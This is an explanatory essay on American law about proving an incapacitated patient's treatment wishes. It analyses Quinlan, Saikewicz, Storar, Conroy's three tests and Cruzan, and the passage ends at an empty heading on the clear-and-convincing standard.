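# What Evidence Establishes an Incapacitated Person's Wishes

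## What has to be proved when a person can no longer say what they want?

Adults who understand a medical decision may generally refuse treatment, even treatment that keeps them alive. When illness or injury destroys that understanding, someone else has to decide, and under American law that person must commonly decide as the patient would have. The decision then depends on evidence of what the patient would have chosen. American courts developed most of their rules about such evidence from the mid-1970s onward, in cases about respirators, feeding tubes and cancer treatment. The best known of the early cases came from New Jersey.

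On April 15, 1975, Karen Ann Quinlan, a woman in her early twenties, stopped breathing at least twice, for fifteen minutes each time. Lack of oxygen severely damaged her brain and left her in a persistent vegetative state. She slept and woke, blinked and cried out, but showed no awareness of anyone around her. A respirator kept her breathing. Her parents at first wanted the doctors to spare no effort. Later, according to Quimbee's study guide *In the Matter of Karen Quinlan, an Alleged Incompetent*, the family recalled three occasions on which she had said that she would not want artificial methods to keep her alive. Her mother, Julia, said in the West Milford Messenger's *End-of-life decisions are 'personal, private family' decisions*, "Knowing my daughter, she never would've wanted to live like that." Her father, Joseph, consulted his priest and signed a release for the removal of life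 support, but her doctor refused to act on it.

When the family went to court, the doctors, the hospital, the county prosecutor and the State of New Jersey all opposed them, as did the guardian ad litem, whom the court had appointed to represent Karen's interests. The judges did not doubt Joseph Quinlan's love for his daughter or his honesty, but it was far from clear what he had to prove. According to a retrospective from Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, removing a respirator might have counted as homicide, or as a breach of the doctor's or the guardian's duty, and nobody had settled who should decide or by what test.

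### Surrogates and how they decide

An incapacitated person is someone who cannot make or communicate the decision at hand. Older opinions, including all those below, use "incompetent". A surrogate is the person who decides instead. Some patients name a surrogate in advance, and a court may appoint one. If neither has happened, a statute often provides one. Under the Utah Code's *Default surrogate* (2025), for example, a default surrogate may decide when no appointed agent or guardian is reasonably available.

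A surrogate who uses substituted judgment tries to decide as the incapacitated person would have, while one who uses best interests asks what would be good for the person. Statutes tend to rank these standards. Under the Hawaii Revised Statutes (2024), a surrogate whom the patient did not choose must follow the patient's wishes, and turns to best interest only if those wishes are "unknown or unclear".

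Substituted judgment and best interest overlap, even though they are ranked. Under a statute reproduced in PocketLaw's *Authority of surrogate*, a surrogate determining a person's best interest must still consider that person's values, so far as the surrogate knows them. A patient's outlook on life can therefore matter under either standard, but only substituted judgment requires it to show what the patient would choose.

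### Four claims in one sentence

"She never would have wanted this" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one of them may do little for the others.

The claim to be proved can be about what the person said, such as whether Karen Quinlan spoke certain words, to whom, and when. A reliable witness could settle that, and a recording could settle it better.

The claim to be proved can be about what she meant. She made her remarks in conversations about other people, who were terminally ill. A listener who believes all the testimony can still wonder whether she had permanent unconsciousness in mind, or a respirator, or was mostly reacting to a sad story.

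The claim to be proved may be a hypothetical one about what the person would choose now. In *In re Quinlan* (1976), the Supreme Court of New Jersey imagined Karen Quinlan "miraculously lucid for an interval", aware that her condition was irreversible and that she would soon return to it. She would then know things she had not known when she made her remarks to friends, so she might stand by those remarks or take them back. Evidence for such a claim need not include any remarks. In *Matter of Conroy* (1985), before the same court, a nephew testified that his 84-year-old aunt would never have allowed a feeding tube. He pointed largely to her fear and avoidance of doctors.

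The claim can also be about what is good for her, which may differ from what she would choose. People make choices that are bad for them, and the law mostly lets them.

Families under strain have no reason to separate what a patient would choose from what is best for her. In 1985 the husband of Nancy Jobes, another New Jersey patient, asked a court to authorize removing her feeding tube. According to the opinion, which CounselStack reproduces, he contended that he and her family had concluded that she would choose to stop the feeding and that stopping was in her best interests. Both may well have been true. But testimony about her character would mainly support the claim about her choice, while testimony about whether she could still feel pain or pleasure would bear mainly on her interests. A court that hears both claims together can easily treat evidence for one as evidence for the other.

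### Which evidence, and how sure

Once it is clear which claim is in dispute, the law asks two further questions about proof.

One question is what evidence the decider may consider. Courts have rules against hearsay, which is a statement made outside court and offered to prove that what it says is true. Karen Quinlan's remarks, as her friends repeated them, could easily count as hearsay, and the state's attorney general argued that the trial judge should not have admitted them.

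The other is how sure the decider has to be. American courts use three common standards of proof:

- *Preponderance of the evidence*: the claim is more likely true than not.
- *Clear and convincing evidence*: the claim is a good deal more certain than that, though some reasonable doubt may remain.
- *Beyond a reasonable doubt*: no reasonable doubt remains, as in a criminal conviction.

In *Addington v Texas* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court required what it called an intermediate standard of proof before a state could commit someone to a mental institution.

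A court can accept a broad range of evidence about a patient's wishes and still set a high standard of proof. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Dept. of Health* (1990), the majority noted that some state courts considered only wishes the patient had actually expressed, while others accepted more general proof of what the patient would have decided. Many courts in both groups required clear and convincing evidence. Even evidence that a court admits may have almost no probative value, meaning that it barely changes how likely the claim is to be true.

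### What Quinlan left to the family

Before 1976, American courts had decided relatively few cases about refusing treatment, and most involved patients whose religion forbade it. That changed with *Quinlan*, in which the New Jersey court ruled for the family on March 31, 1976. The judges reasoned that a lucid Karen could have refused the respirator, and that the state's interest in preserving her life weakened as the treatment grew more invasive and the prognosis worse. They concluded that she should not lose this right by becoming incapacitated.

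The judges still had to determine what she would have chosen. They held that her remarks to friends carried too little weight as evidence of her choice, a holding they later regretted. Yet they concluded that the "only practical way" to preserve her right was to let her guardian and family give their "best judgment" on whether she would have used it. If the family thought she would, society should accept that answer, because the judges thought the overwhelming majority of people would choose the same for themselves or for those closest to them.

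The right was Karen's, and the court agreed with the trial judge that Joseph Quinlan had no constitutional right of his own, as a parent, to have the respirator removed. But it made him guardian of her person, which the trial judge had refused to do for fear that a father's anguish would distort his decisions.

*Quinlan* mostly required proof of Karen's prognosis. The guardian and family had to agree, the attending physicians had to conclude that she had no reasonable possibility of returning to a "cognitive, sapient state", and a hospital ethics committee had to concur with that prognosis. If all of them did, the doctors could withdraw the respirator without civil or criminal liability. Nobody outside the family had to check the family's view of what Karen would have wanted. The Supreme Court of New Jersey conceded as much in *Conroy*, where it remarked that "prognosis committee" would have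 been a more accurate name for the ethics committee. In the same passage, it described *Quinlan* as having required a showing sufficient to demonstrate her wishes, but that requirement is hard to find in the 1976 opinion.

The family's answer therefore rested on their closeness to Karen and a guess about what nearly everybody would want. Closeness is some evidence of a patient's wishes, although the U.S. Supreme Court later cautioned that there is "no automatic assurance" that relatives see things as the patient would have. The guess was probably safe enough for a patient with no prospect of regaining awareness, but such a guess helps much less when most people would accept the treatment, or when the patient is very unlike most people. Both were true of the man in the next important case.

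### People who never had capacity

Joseph Saikewicz was sixty-seven and had lived in Massachusetts state institutions since 1923. He had a mental age of about two years and eight months, and when staff asked whether he was in pain, he could not answer intelligibly. In April 1976 doctors diagnosed an acute leukemia that was invariably fatal. Chemotherapy offered him a 30 to 40 percent chance of remission, which would probably last between two and thirteen months. Without it he would die within weeks or months, probably with little pain. The drugs would make him sicker at first, and because he could not understand why he had a needle in his arm, staff would probably have to restrain him, possibly for days. His two sisters preferred not to attend the hearing, so no family member was there to say what he would have wanted. He had also never been able to form a view about such treatment that they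 could have remembered.

In *Superintendent of Belchertown State School v. Saikewicz* (1977), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court upheld an order withholding chemotherapy from Saikewicz, although most people who can make that choice accept the treatment. The court applied the doctrine of substituted judgment, holding that the right decision was the one Saikewicz would make if he were competent but took into account his present and future incapacity. It traced the doctrine to property law. In 1816 an English court had authorized a gift from an incapacitated person's estate to someone whom that person had no duty to support, acting as nearly as possible on the motives that would have moved the owner.

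The judges dealt well with the majority's preference for treatment. Other patients know why they are suffering, and hope makes the suffering tolerable. The judges wrote that the fair comparison would be with how many people would agree to treatment if they knew only that something strange and painful was about to happen to them, in unfamiliar surroundings and perhaps under restraint, for a benefit they could not understand.

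The proof of Saikewicz's own choice is another matter. The trial judge had listed six considerations against treatment:

- his age
- his inability to cooperate
- the side effects
- the low chance of remission
- the certainty of immediate suffering
- the quality of life he could expect even in remission (which the higher court took to mean continuing pain and disorientation)

All of these concern how the treatment would affect him, and none is evidence of a decision he was disposed to make. The guardian ad litem had relied on much the same facts to conclude that withholding treatment was in his "best interests". The court comes close to conceding the point in a footnote. It quotes a law professor named Robertson, who wrote that substituted judgment gives no license to "impute to him preferences he never had". Robertson continued that if a person's preferences are unknown, others must act on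 those that a reasonable, competent person would have in that situation. This is an objective test, even if it is called substituted judgment.

The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court chose its words because it thought that always treating people like Saikewicz would deny them an option open to everyone else, and so mark their lives as worth less. This is a good argument against automatic treatment, but it cannot replace the missing preference. As safeguards in later cases, the court said that the guardian ad litem should present every reasonable argument for treatment, and that the judge must order it if not persuaded that the person would have refused. The court declined to follow New Jersey in leaving the decision to families, doctors and ethics committees.

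Still, if courts can attribute a choice to someone who never made one, they can attribute many kinds of choice to that person. *Matter of McKnight*, a later Massachusetts case, describes a 1987 settlement that allowed courts to use substituted judgment to authorize "aversive procedures" on disabled clients. These procedures use unpleasant stimuli to discourage behavior. *Tipping the Scales*, an article on the guardianship of a boy named Brandon, reports that a Massachusetts court approved an electric-shock device for him when he was twelve and profoundly disabled. His behavior had become life-threatening, so the order may have been defensible. If so, the justification is the harm the shocks would spare him, and it is better to argue that openly than to attribute a decision to the child.

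New York's highest court rejected this approach. John Storar was fifty-two, with a mental age of about eighteen months. He was dying of bladder cancer and losing blood, and he needed transfusions to stay alive. His mother and guardian first consented to them, then withdrew consent. Casebriefs' *In re Storar* recounts that two lower courts sided with her. On March 31, 1981, five years after *Quinlan*, the Court of Appeals reversed them. In a passage the U.S. Supreme Court later quoted, the New York judges called it "unrealistic" to try to determine what Storar would want if he were competent. They looked at his condition instead. The transfusions did not cause excessive pain, and without them his mental and physical abilities would deteriorate. The court held that a parent's feeling that it was best to stop was not enough to justify stopping. In a companion case, the same judges let doctors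 remove a respirator from an 83-year-old man because he had made his wishes known while he still could.

The results for Saikewicz and Storar are easier to reconcile than the reasoning. Chemotherapy would have frightened and hurt Saikewicz for an uncertain gain, whereas Storar could tolerate his transfusions and was worse off without them. A judge could have reached both results by applying the best-interests standard, without considering what either man would have chosen. New York's account is more candid, but it also needs a qualification. Saikewicz did have wishes, which he expressed with gestures and grunts, but he had never had a wish about whether to endure pain for more months of life, because he could not understand that choice. Searching for evidence of a person's wishes about treatment assumes that the person was once able to form such wishes.

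Many people who could once have formed wishes about their treatment never considered the matter, or mentioned it only in passing. In *Conroy*, the Supreme Court of New Jersey wrote that it can be "naive to pretend" that a surrogate is carrying out such a patient's own choice. The court therefore set out three tests, each requiring less evidence of the patient's wishes than the last and more evidence of suffering.

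## What do the three tests of In re Conroy require?

Claire Conroy lived in one house from childhood until 1979, when she had become confused and her nephew, Thomas Whittemore, moved her to a nursing home. She had worked for a cosmetics company from her teens until her early sixties. She never married and had very few friends. In *In Re Conroy* (1983), the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, noted that she was devoted to her three sisters and her cats. The last sister died in 1975, leaving Whittemore as Conroy's only living relative. He had known her for over fifty years, and a court made him her guardian.

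In July 1982 her doctor saw that she was not eating enough and ran a feeding tube through her nose into her stomach. Staff later tried twice to feed her by mouth, but she could not swallow enough to live on. During the same hospital stay, two surgeons advised amputating her gangrenous leg to save her life. Whittemore refused because he was confident she would not have wanted the operation, and she survived the gangrene without it.

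When the request to remove her feeding tube came to trial, Conroy was 84. She lay curled in bed with heart disease, diabetes and bedsores, and she could not speak. Unlike Karen Quinlan, she was awake. Her eyes sometimes followed people, she occasionally smiled when someone combed her hair, and she sometimes moaned when staff moved her or fed her through the tube. Two doctors testified that she was neither comatose nor vegetative, and that her mind would probably never improve. Neither could say for certain whether she felt pain. Both expected that without the tube she would die of dehydration in about a week, perhaps painfully.

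The trial judge visited her bedside, concluded that her life had become "impossibly and permanently burdensome", and gave Whittemore permission. The guardian ad litem appealed, and Conroy died with the tube in place before the appeal was decided. The Appellate Division still held that the trial judge had authorized euthanasia. Its judges thought the tube supplied a basic necessity and was not really medical treatment. They also thought that a guardian's judgment should be enough to end treatment only for incurable patients who were brain dead, comatose or vegetative.

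The Supreme Court of New Jersey reversed that decision on January 17, 1985, with one of the seven justices dissenting in part. The majority compared a feeding tube to a respirator and held that a patient could refuse either. Under an old distinction, doctors must always give "ordinary" treatment, while "extraordinary" treatment is optional. The majority discarded this distinction except where the particular patient would have drawn it. They wanted decisions to depend on the patient's wishes and on her experience of pain and enjoyment. In the three tests, they tried to define how much of one can make up for a lack of the other.

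### The tests, element by element

To satisfy the subjective test, a surrogate must make it clear that "the particular patient would have refused the treatment under the circumstances involved". What a reasonable or average person would choose is irrelevant, a change from *Quinlan*, where the same court relied on what the overwhelming majority of people would want. The evidence can range from a living will to a pattern of past decisions, and its weight depends on factors such as how specific and considered it is. The test can be met even if the patient is not in pain.

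The surrogate still needs at least as much medical evidence as a capable patient would need to give informed consent. This includes the prognosis with and without treatment, the pain and loss of dignity that each course would probably bring, and the alternatives. A surrogate who does not know these facts can hardly say what the patient would have chosen.

The limited-objective test has two parts. There must be "some trustworthy evidence" that the patient would have refused, but it can be too vague, casual or remote for the subjective test. The court's example was an informal reaction to somebody else's illness and treatment. It must also be clear that the burdens of the patient's continued life with the treatment outweigh its benefits to her. The court spelled out that comparison in some detail. The patient must be suffering unavoidable pain, and must be going to suffer it for the rest of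 her expected life. The surrogate then works out what the court called the "net burdens" of prolonging that life:

*net burdens = pain and suffering with treatment − pain the patient would probably feel if treatment stopped*

These net burdens must "markedly outweigh" any physical pleasure, emotional enjoyment or intellectual satisfaction that the patient can still get from life. Nobody can put real numbers on the burdens, but subtracting the suffering that withdrawal would cause can change the result. Suppose a patient would live for ten months with a feeding tube, in constant pain, or die within a week without it, in rather worse pain. The pain of that week counts against removing the tube, but probably still leaves a large net burden. If she feels hardly any pain with the tube in, the net burden may be zero or even negative, because removing the tube would add to her suffering. Pain that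 drugs could relieve is avoidable, so the surrogate must also find out what drugs could do.

The pure-objective test requires no evidence that the patient would have refused treatment. The net burdens must again clearly and markedly outweigh the benefits, and the patient's pain must be recurring, unavoidable and so severe that continuing treatment would be inhumane.

| Test | Evidence that the patient would have refused | Pain required | Burdens against benefits |
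|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective | Clear | None | No balance required |
| Limited-objective | Some, and trustworthy | Unavoidable, for the rest of the patient's life | Net burdens markedly outweigh benefits |
| Pure-objective | None | Recurring, unavoidable and severe enough to make treatment inhumane | Net burdens clearly and markedly outweigh benefits |

If a patient once expressed a wish to be kept alive in spite of any pain, nobody may withdraw her treatment, however bad the pain becomes. The court required clear evidence before a wish to refuse treatment could be decisive, but it did not say how firmly a patient must have expressed a wish to live. A wish to live may therefore need less proof. That would fit the majority's view that any mistake in a doubtful case should be "in favor of preserving life".

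The majority also barred surrogates from weighing the patient's personal worth, her usefulness to society or the value of her life to others. A surrogate also may not assume that someone with limited abilities and a poor prognosis is not enjoying what remains of her life.

### Why Whittemore's evidence fell short

The court reversed the ruling against Whittemore, but it also held that his evidence would not have satisfied any of the three tests.

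Conroy's nephew said that, as far as he knew, she had never seen a doctor before 1979. When she had pneumonia, he said, nobody could bring a doctor in, so his wife, a registered nurse, tried to get her through it. His wife once took her to an emergency room, but Conroy, "as foggy as she was", snapped out of it and would not sign herself in. He said that all she and her sisters had wanted was to have their bills paid and die in their own house.

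The majority thought this was enough for the limited-objective test but "certainly not" the clear showing the subjective test requires. They pointed out that Conroy had let her nephew's wife care for her through several illnesses, and that nobody had established whether this included giving her drugs. This is a fair point, because someone who refuses hospitals but takes antibiotics from a relative may dislike doctors and institutions more than treatment itself. If that was true of Conroy, it is much less clear what she would have thought of a feeding tube.

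Other judges read the same testimony differently. The Appellate Division observed that nobody in the case claimed Whittemore was mistaken about what Conroy would have wanted. In the New Jersey Supreme Court, six justices found his account of her life trustworthy, but Justice Alan Handler, who dissented in part, thought there was no reliable evidence of her wishes, which would have left only the pure-objective test. The majority gave examples of trustworthy evidence but did not define it, so two careful guardians could easily disagree about whether they had any.

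The medical evidence was worse. The doctors agreed that removing the tube would cause pain for up to a week, or at least until she fell into a coma. There was little or no evidence of how much pain she would suffer during perhaps a year with the tube in. Her moans might have been reflexes, and she had pulled at the tube, but perhaps not on purpose. Her doctor thought her contracted legs might be causing pain or might be a reaction to it. On that record, the net burdens could easily have been negative, and neither objective test could be met.

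The majority listed what the guardian should have looked into if Conroy had still been alive:

- her ethical, moral and religious beliefs
- what she might have told people other than her nephew about medical treatment, her values and her goals
- how she had reacted when her sisters and others fell ill and died
- what she had said about not wanting to be in a nursing home
- what a neurologist could say about her capacity for pain and pleasure (the trial judge had turned down an offer of such testimony as superfluous)
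- the discomfort and risks of the tube, and the effect of the restraints that kept her from pulling it out
- other ways of giving her food and water

The medical items on this list are reasonable, and a guardian could probably have covered most of them in a few days. The personal items are harder, because Conroy's sisters were dead and she had very few friends, and it is not obvious whom Whittemore should have asked. According to a Senate report the court cited, more than half of nursing-home residents had no surviving parents, siblings or children. Many of the people the court designed the tests for would have had few or no witnesses to their wishes.

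### Who decides, and who checks the decision

In *Quinlan* the court had relied on a close family and a hospital committee. The justices doubted that this would work in nursing homes. Few homes had such committees, doctors visited rarely (Conroy's came about once a month), and Senate investigators had reported neglect and cruelty in many homes. On the other hand, decisions in nursing homes are seldom urgent, which leaves time for an investigation. The court set out the following procedure:

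1. A judge decides whether the patient lacks capacity for this particular decision, on clear and convincing proof that includes evidence from at least two doctors who have examined her. An earlier general guardianship, like the one from 1979, does not settle the matter.
2. The judge appoints a guardian, or checks that an existing guardian is suitable. This means looking at how well the guardian knows the patient, and at possible motives and conflicts of interest.
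3. Anyone who thinks that treatment should stop notifies the ombudsman, a state official who investigates complaints about the care of elderly people in institutions. The ombudsman treats every such notice as a possible case of abuse, and has to investigate.
4. Two doctors with no connection to the nursing home or to the attending physician confirm the patient's condition and prognosis.
5. The guardian decides in good faith whether one of the tests is met. The attending physician and the ombudsman must agree. Under either objective test, the patient's spouse, parents and children must agree too, or her next of kin if she has none of these.

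Nobody who follows this procedure is liable for the result, unless they act in bad faith.

Ordinarily the guardian, not a judge, weighs the evidence of the patient's wishes, and the guardian may also be the chief witness, as Whittemore was. The ombudsman is the main check on the guardian, since the doctors only confirm medical facts and the guardian may be the only family. Siegal (1986), in *In re Conroy*, a commentary in the *Pace Law Review*, objected that the court had announced a broad right and then severely limited it through the steps needed to use it. The complaint has some force, because a patient in severe pain has to wait for those steps to be completed. But without them, nobody outside the nursing home might ever review the decision for a patient who has no visitors.

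The ruling covered only elderly nursing-home residents who had once been able to decide for themselves, who now had severe and permanent mental and physical impairments, and who would probably die within about a year even with treatment. The court limited the ruling to nursing homes because special state laws apply to their residents. It expressly left open the case of an adult who had never had capacity, such as Joseph Saikewicz.

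The one-year limit makes some sense for the objective tests, where a mistake harms the patient less if she has little time left. It is harder to defend for the subjective test. The justices wrote in the same opinion that a capable person's right to refuse treatment does not depend on her condition or prognosis, and that she keeps this right when she loses capacity. If so, clear proof that she would have refused should be enough whether she has one year to live or twenty. The court adopted this view two years later.

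### Does pain crowd out everything else?

Handler agreed with the majority that the court should rule on patients like Conroy, and he accepted that when a patient's wishes are unknown, someone must decide based on the patient's best interests. He objected to measuring those interests mainly by pain. He wrote that under the tests, Conroy would have died just as she did, "with the nasogastric tube still in her body".

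Part of his argument was that doctors can nearly always control pain in dying patients. He cited a hospice that reported complete control in more than 99 percent of its patients, and a presidential commission on medical ethics that found fewer than half of cancer patients have substantial problems with pain. Pain is also hard to assess in people who cannot speak. If withdrawal requires unavoidable pain, and pain is rarely both unavoidable and provable, the objective tests will keep nearly everyone on treatment. Residents are also less likely to qualify for withdrawal if their nursing home relieves pain well.

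The rest of his argument was about values. Some people hate depending on others at least as much as they fear pain. Others care intensely about privacy, or about not having strangers handle their bodies. Tests that focus on pain don't help a patient who held such views but never stated them clearly.

Handler wanted surrogates to weigh a wider set of medically established facts. The patient should be terminally ill and close to death, have permanently lost conscious thought, and have at least one major organ or bodily system that had failed beyond repair. Pain would also count, as would physical deterioration such as ulcers, gangrene and incontinence.

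The majority answered that wider powers to judge other people's lives would create "an intolerable risk" for isolated and defenseless people with physical or mental handicaps. The Appellate Division had similarly warned against letting doctors, relatives and judges decide whose lives were too low in quality to preserve. Handler replied that quality of life need not mean usefulness to society, a measure the presidential commission had also rejected. He added that humiliation and dependence could not be too vague to investigate, because the majority already told surrogates to gather evidence about them.

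Handler was right that the majority's tests have a gap. The limited-objective test directs the surrogate to consider humiliation and dependence, but withdrawal still requires unavoidable pain, so under that test a patient who is humiliated but not in pain stays on treatment. Siegal also thought pain was an unreasonably narrow measure. The Supreme Court of New Jersey itself later seemed to take a broader view in *Matter of Peter by Johanning* (1987), where it counted embarrassment, helplessness and rage among the burdens but admitted that these can be difficult or impossible to measure.

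Handler's own standard has two problems, though. Where a person's values are unknown, he would rely on the factors that "generally and normally shape basic human moral values". This amounts to attributing what most people care about to a patient who may have cared about something else. The standard may also not have helped Conroy. Handler described her as unconscious, and the trial judge had found no cognitive functioning, but the majority put her among patients who are awake and can interact a little with their surroundings. If the majority was right, she had not lost conscious thought and would have failed Handler's standard too.

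The majority's caution is most persuasive when nothing is known about the patient. In that case, a stranger who decides that her life lacks dignity is mostly expressing a personal reaction, whereas nearly everyone wants to be spared severe pain. The caution is less persuasive when there is some evidence of what she valued. If several people remember that she dreaded being washed and fed by others, it is strange to accept this as a reason to consider withdrawing treatment and then ignore it when deciding whether to do so.

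### Is the limited-objective test a real middle ground?

The limited-objective test requires both some evidence of a patient's wishes and evidence of suffering, but stronger evidence of wishes does not reduce the suffering required unless it makes those wishes clear. For example, two patients might each have about a year to live and be in no pain. One said once, after visiting a neighbor, that she would hate to be on a feeding tube. The other told several people over many years that she would never want to be kept alive when she could no longer recognize anyone, and her guardian judges that this falls just short of clear proof. The second patient left far better evidence, but the test treats them alike. Both must stay on treatment unless they come to suffer unavoidable pain that markedly outweighs whatever they enjoy. If a diary then turned up that made the second patient's wishes clear,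 the pain requirement would no longer apply to her.

One could defend the test as a way of working out what the patient would choose, since pain is itself some evidence of that. A vague remark about machines leaves doubt about whether the speaker had this situation in mind, but there is less doubt if the situation is a year of pain that no drug can relieve, because most people would refuse treatment then. Together, the remark and the pain might make it quite probable that the patient would refuse, even though neither would do so alone.

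The court did not adopt this reasoning, although it is a sensible way to treat evidence. It called both objective tests "best interests" tests and based them on the state's power to protect people who cannot protect themselves. The balance also counts only what the patient feels, so her values no longer matter once the first requirement is met. Siegal also read the opinion as setting out one substituted-judgment test and two narrow best-interests tests.

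So the limited-objective test is better understood as a best-interests test that also requires some evidence of the patient's wishes. It can still be coherent. The worst mistake a surrogate can make under such a test is to end the life of someone who would have wanted to go on. Trustworthy evidence that the patient leaned toward refusing treatment makes this mistake less likely, so it is reasonable to require less pain before withdrawing treatment when such evidence exists. Meeting the evidence requirement does not make the decision the patient's own.

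The tests disadvantage patients whom nobody remembers well. Two patients could have made the same remark and now be in the same pain, which is bad but not severe enough to make treatment inhumane. If one has a friend who can report the remark, a surrogate may stop her treatment. The other has outlived her friends, so she must stay on treatment until her pain gets worse.

### What New Jersey has kept

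The court soon changed which patients the tests cover. In *Peter*, which concerned a woman in a persistent vegetative state, it extended the subjective test to all incapacitated patients, whatever their condition or life expectancy. It also stopped using the objective tests for vegetative patients, who as far as anyone can tell feel no pain or pleasure for a surrogate to weigh. For vegetative patients whose wishes are unclear, it returned to the *Quinlan* approach, which it applied the same day to a younger nursing-home patient in *Matter of Jobes* (1987).

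The New Jersey Administrative Code's *Title 17, Chapter 41* adopts all three tests for conscious residents of care facilities who cannot make the decision, have severe and permanent impairments, and probably have less than a year to live. The ombudsman's office asks relatives, friends and staff about the resident's intent, and sends two independent doctors to assess her condition, including her pain and whether drugs could reduce it. The wording differs slightly from the 1985 opinion. The limited-objective test still requires the burdens to outweigh the benefits, but omits the word "markedly". The provision on the subjective test no longer mentions the ombudsman's agreement, which the other two tests still require.

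A surrogate need not use this procedure if the resident is under 60, has a valid advance directive or a physician's order about life-sustaining treatment, or is the subject of a court case about the decision. It is also not required if the treatment is not medically indicated or if a regional ethics committee has reviewed and supported the proposal. The NJ Office of the Long-Term Care Ombudsman's *New Jersey's Long Term Care Regional Ethics Committees* (2023) describes these committees as impartial bodies that make non-binding recommendations.

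The 2022 text of the chapter was set to expire that April, but as of September 2024 the New Jersey Administrative Code still contained the part on life-sustaining treatment and cited *Conroy* and *Peter* as the basis for the ombudsman's role. In teaching slides from 2022 or later, the New Jersey State Bar Association says the subjective test applies regardless of the patient's medical condition or life expectancy.

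The level of proof has also become more explicit. In 1985 the court required only that the patient's refusal be "clear", though it cited an earlier sterilization case that had required clear and convincing evidence. In *Peter* the court explicitly adopted that standard for the subjective test, and the regulation repeats it. A New Jersey surrogate who cannot meet the standard can still rely on the two objective tests for a conscious resident near death, or on the family's best judgment for a vegetative patient.

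## Why may a state demand clear and convincing evidence?

The parents of Nancy Cruzan, an unconscious patient in Missouri, asked a hospital to stop her tube feeding. The state's highest court held that the feeding had to continue unless there was clear and convincing evidence that she would have refused it. The U.S. Supreme Court then had to decide whether the Constitution lets a state require such strong evidence.

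Cruzan was 25 when she lost control of her car in Jasper County, Missouri, early on January 11, 1983. Judge Robertson (1988) gave the timing in *Cruzan by Cruzan v. Harmon*, his opinion for the Missouri court. A trooper got the call at 12:54 a.m. and found her six minutes later, face down in a ditch with no detectable breathing or heartbeat. Paramedics arrived at 1:09 and had restored both by 1:12. Her brain had gone without oxygen for an estimated twelve to fourteen minutes, and about six minutes is enough to cause permanent damage.

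She was in a coma for about three weeks. Then she seemed to improve a little and could swallow some food, and on February 7 surgeons put a feeding tube into her stomach to help her recover. Her father and her then husband both consented in writing, according to the family's lawyers (Kelly, Colby and colleagues, 1989, *Petition for Writ of Certiorari to the Missouri Supreme Court*). But she never regained consciousness. By the trial she was in a state hospital, in a persistent vegetative state. She breathed without a machine and was not terminally ill, and doctors thought she could live another thirty years.

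Her parents and guardians, Joe and Joyce Cruzan, wrote to the hospital in May 1987 asking it to stop the feeding. The administrator would not do so without a court order, and a probate judge told them they would need one even to take her home and stop the feeding there. They sued in October.

### What people remembered her saying

The main witness at the trial was Athena Comer, who had worked with Cruzan and shared a house with her for several months. Justice William Brennan later quoted much of the testimony in his U.S. Supreme Court dissent. About a year before the crash, the two women had talked about Comer's sister, who had suddenly fallen ill and died overnight. Comer's family had learned that the sister would have been in a vegetative state if she had survived. Comer called the conversation "very serious" and said it lasted about half an hour without interruption. By Comer's account,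 Cruzan said several times that she would not want to live that way, and that she did not want to live if she could not be at least halfway normal and do things for herself. Cruzan also said she hoped her whole family knew this, because she understood that such decisions were usually up to the family.

Cruzan's sister, Christy, described two serious conversations with Cruzan from about a year and a half before the crash. In the first, a day or two after their niece was stillborn, Cruzan thought it might be part of a "greater plan" that the baby, who would have been badly damaged if she had lived, did not have to face "the possible life of mere existence". A month later, their grandmother had just died after a long struggle with heart problems, and Cruzan said it was better for her that medical treatment had not kept bringing her back from the point of death.

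Christy and Joyce also told the court what they believed. Christy said she knew from "a lifetime of experience" that her sister would want the feeding to stop. Joyce said that if anyone else in the family were lying there, Nancy "would be doing for us what we are trying to do for her".

Comer's testimony was the strongest, because Cruzan had talked about almost exactly the condition she later fell into. Cruzan's mother inferred her daughter's wishes from her character, which she was well placed to judge. But none of these witnesses reported Cruzan mentioning a feeding tube.

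Judge Charles Teel ruled for the parents on July 27, 1988. He found that Cruzan's "somewhat serious conversation" with her housemate "suggests" that she would not wish to continue the feeding. In the same judgment, he found the facts of her medical condition on "clear and convincing evidence". Nobody had told him he needed to apply that standard to her wishes, and he did not use the phrase when discussing them.

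### The reversal in Missouri

The state appealed. Thad McCanse, Cruzan's guardian ad litem, also appealed, although he agreed with Teel. He thought it was his duty to take the first Missouri case of its kind to the state's highest court.

On November 16, 1988, that court reversed Teel by four votes to three. Robertson wrote for the majority that Missouri's interest was in life itself, whatever its quality, and called that interest "unqualified". The parents could therefore stop the feeding only if Cruzan had followed the formalities of the state's living will law or there was "clear and convincing, inherently reliable evidence" of her wishes. The majority found neither. It treated what Cruzan had told her housemate as an informal reaction to someone else's illness, and followed New Jersey's view that such reactions do not clearly prove a patient's intent.

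Robertson also argued that refusing treatment, like consenting to it, has to be an informed decision, and that nobody can make an informed decision about hypothetical circumstances. But a living will is also a decision about hypothetical circumstances, so his argument would rule out living wills, which the majority was willing to accept.

A living will would probably not have helped Cruzan. Missouri's living-will law took effect only after her accident. It applied to patients who would die within a short time whatever doctors did, and it expressly excluded feeding tubes from the treatments a person could refuse by signing the form. The majority left open whether patients had a broader right to refuse treatment under the common law, but someone in Cruzan's position could not have met the demand for formality just by filling in the state's form.

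The majority decided for itself that the testimony did not meet the stricter standard, rather than sending the case back to Teel to decide. According to Kelly and colleagues, Judge Higgins objected in dissent that the majority had ignored the trial judge's findings and substituted its own. Judge Blackmar, who also dissented, observed that patients and families made such decisions every day without going to court. He doubted that this case would have come up if Cruzan had not been in a state hospital.

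### What the U.S. Supreme Court decided

On June 25, 1990, the U.S. Supreme Court affirmed the Missouri decision by five votes to four. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote for the majority, which held that a state may require clear and convincing evidence when a guardian seeks to stop the artificial feeding of a person in a persistent vegetative state. The LSU Law Center describes the ruling as "only permissive" because the Constitution does not require this standard. A state may instead ask for less proof or trust the family, as New Jersey does for vegetative patients.

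The majority assumed, for the purposes of the case, that a capable person has a constitutional right to refuse lifesaving food and water. But it held that Missouri did not have to accept the substituted judgment of close relatives without substantial proof that their views matched the patient's. Rehnquist did not doubt that the Cruzans were loving parents, and he wrote that they "would surely qualify" if the Constitution required states to trust anyone with such a judgment.

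Justice Antonin Scalia joined the majority but would have gone further. He thought federal courts should stay out of this field and that Missouri's voters could decide to keep a patient alive even when clear and convincing evidence showed she would not want it.

### How sure is "clear and convincing"?

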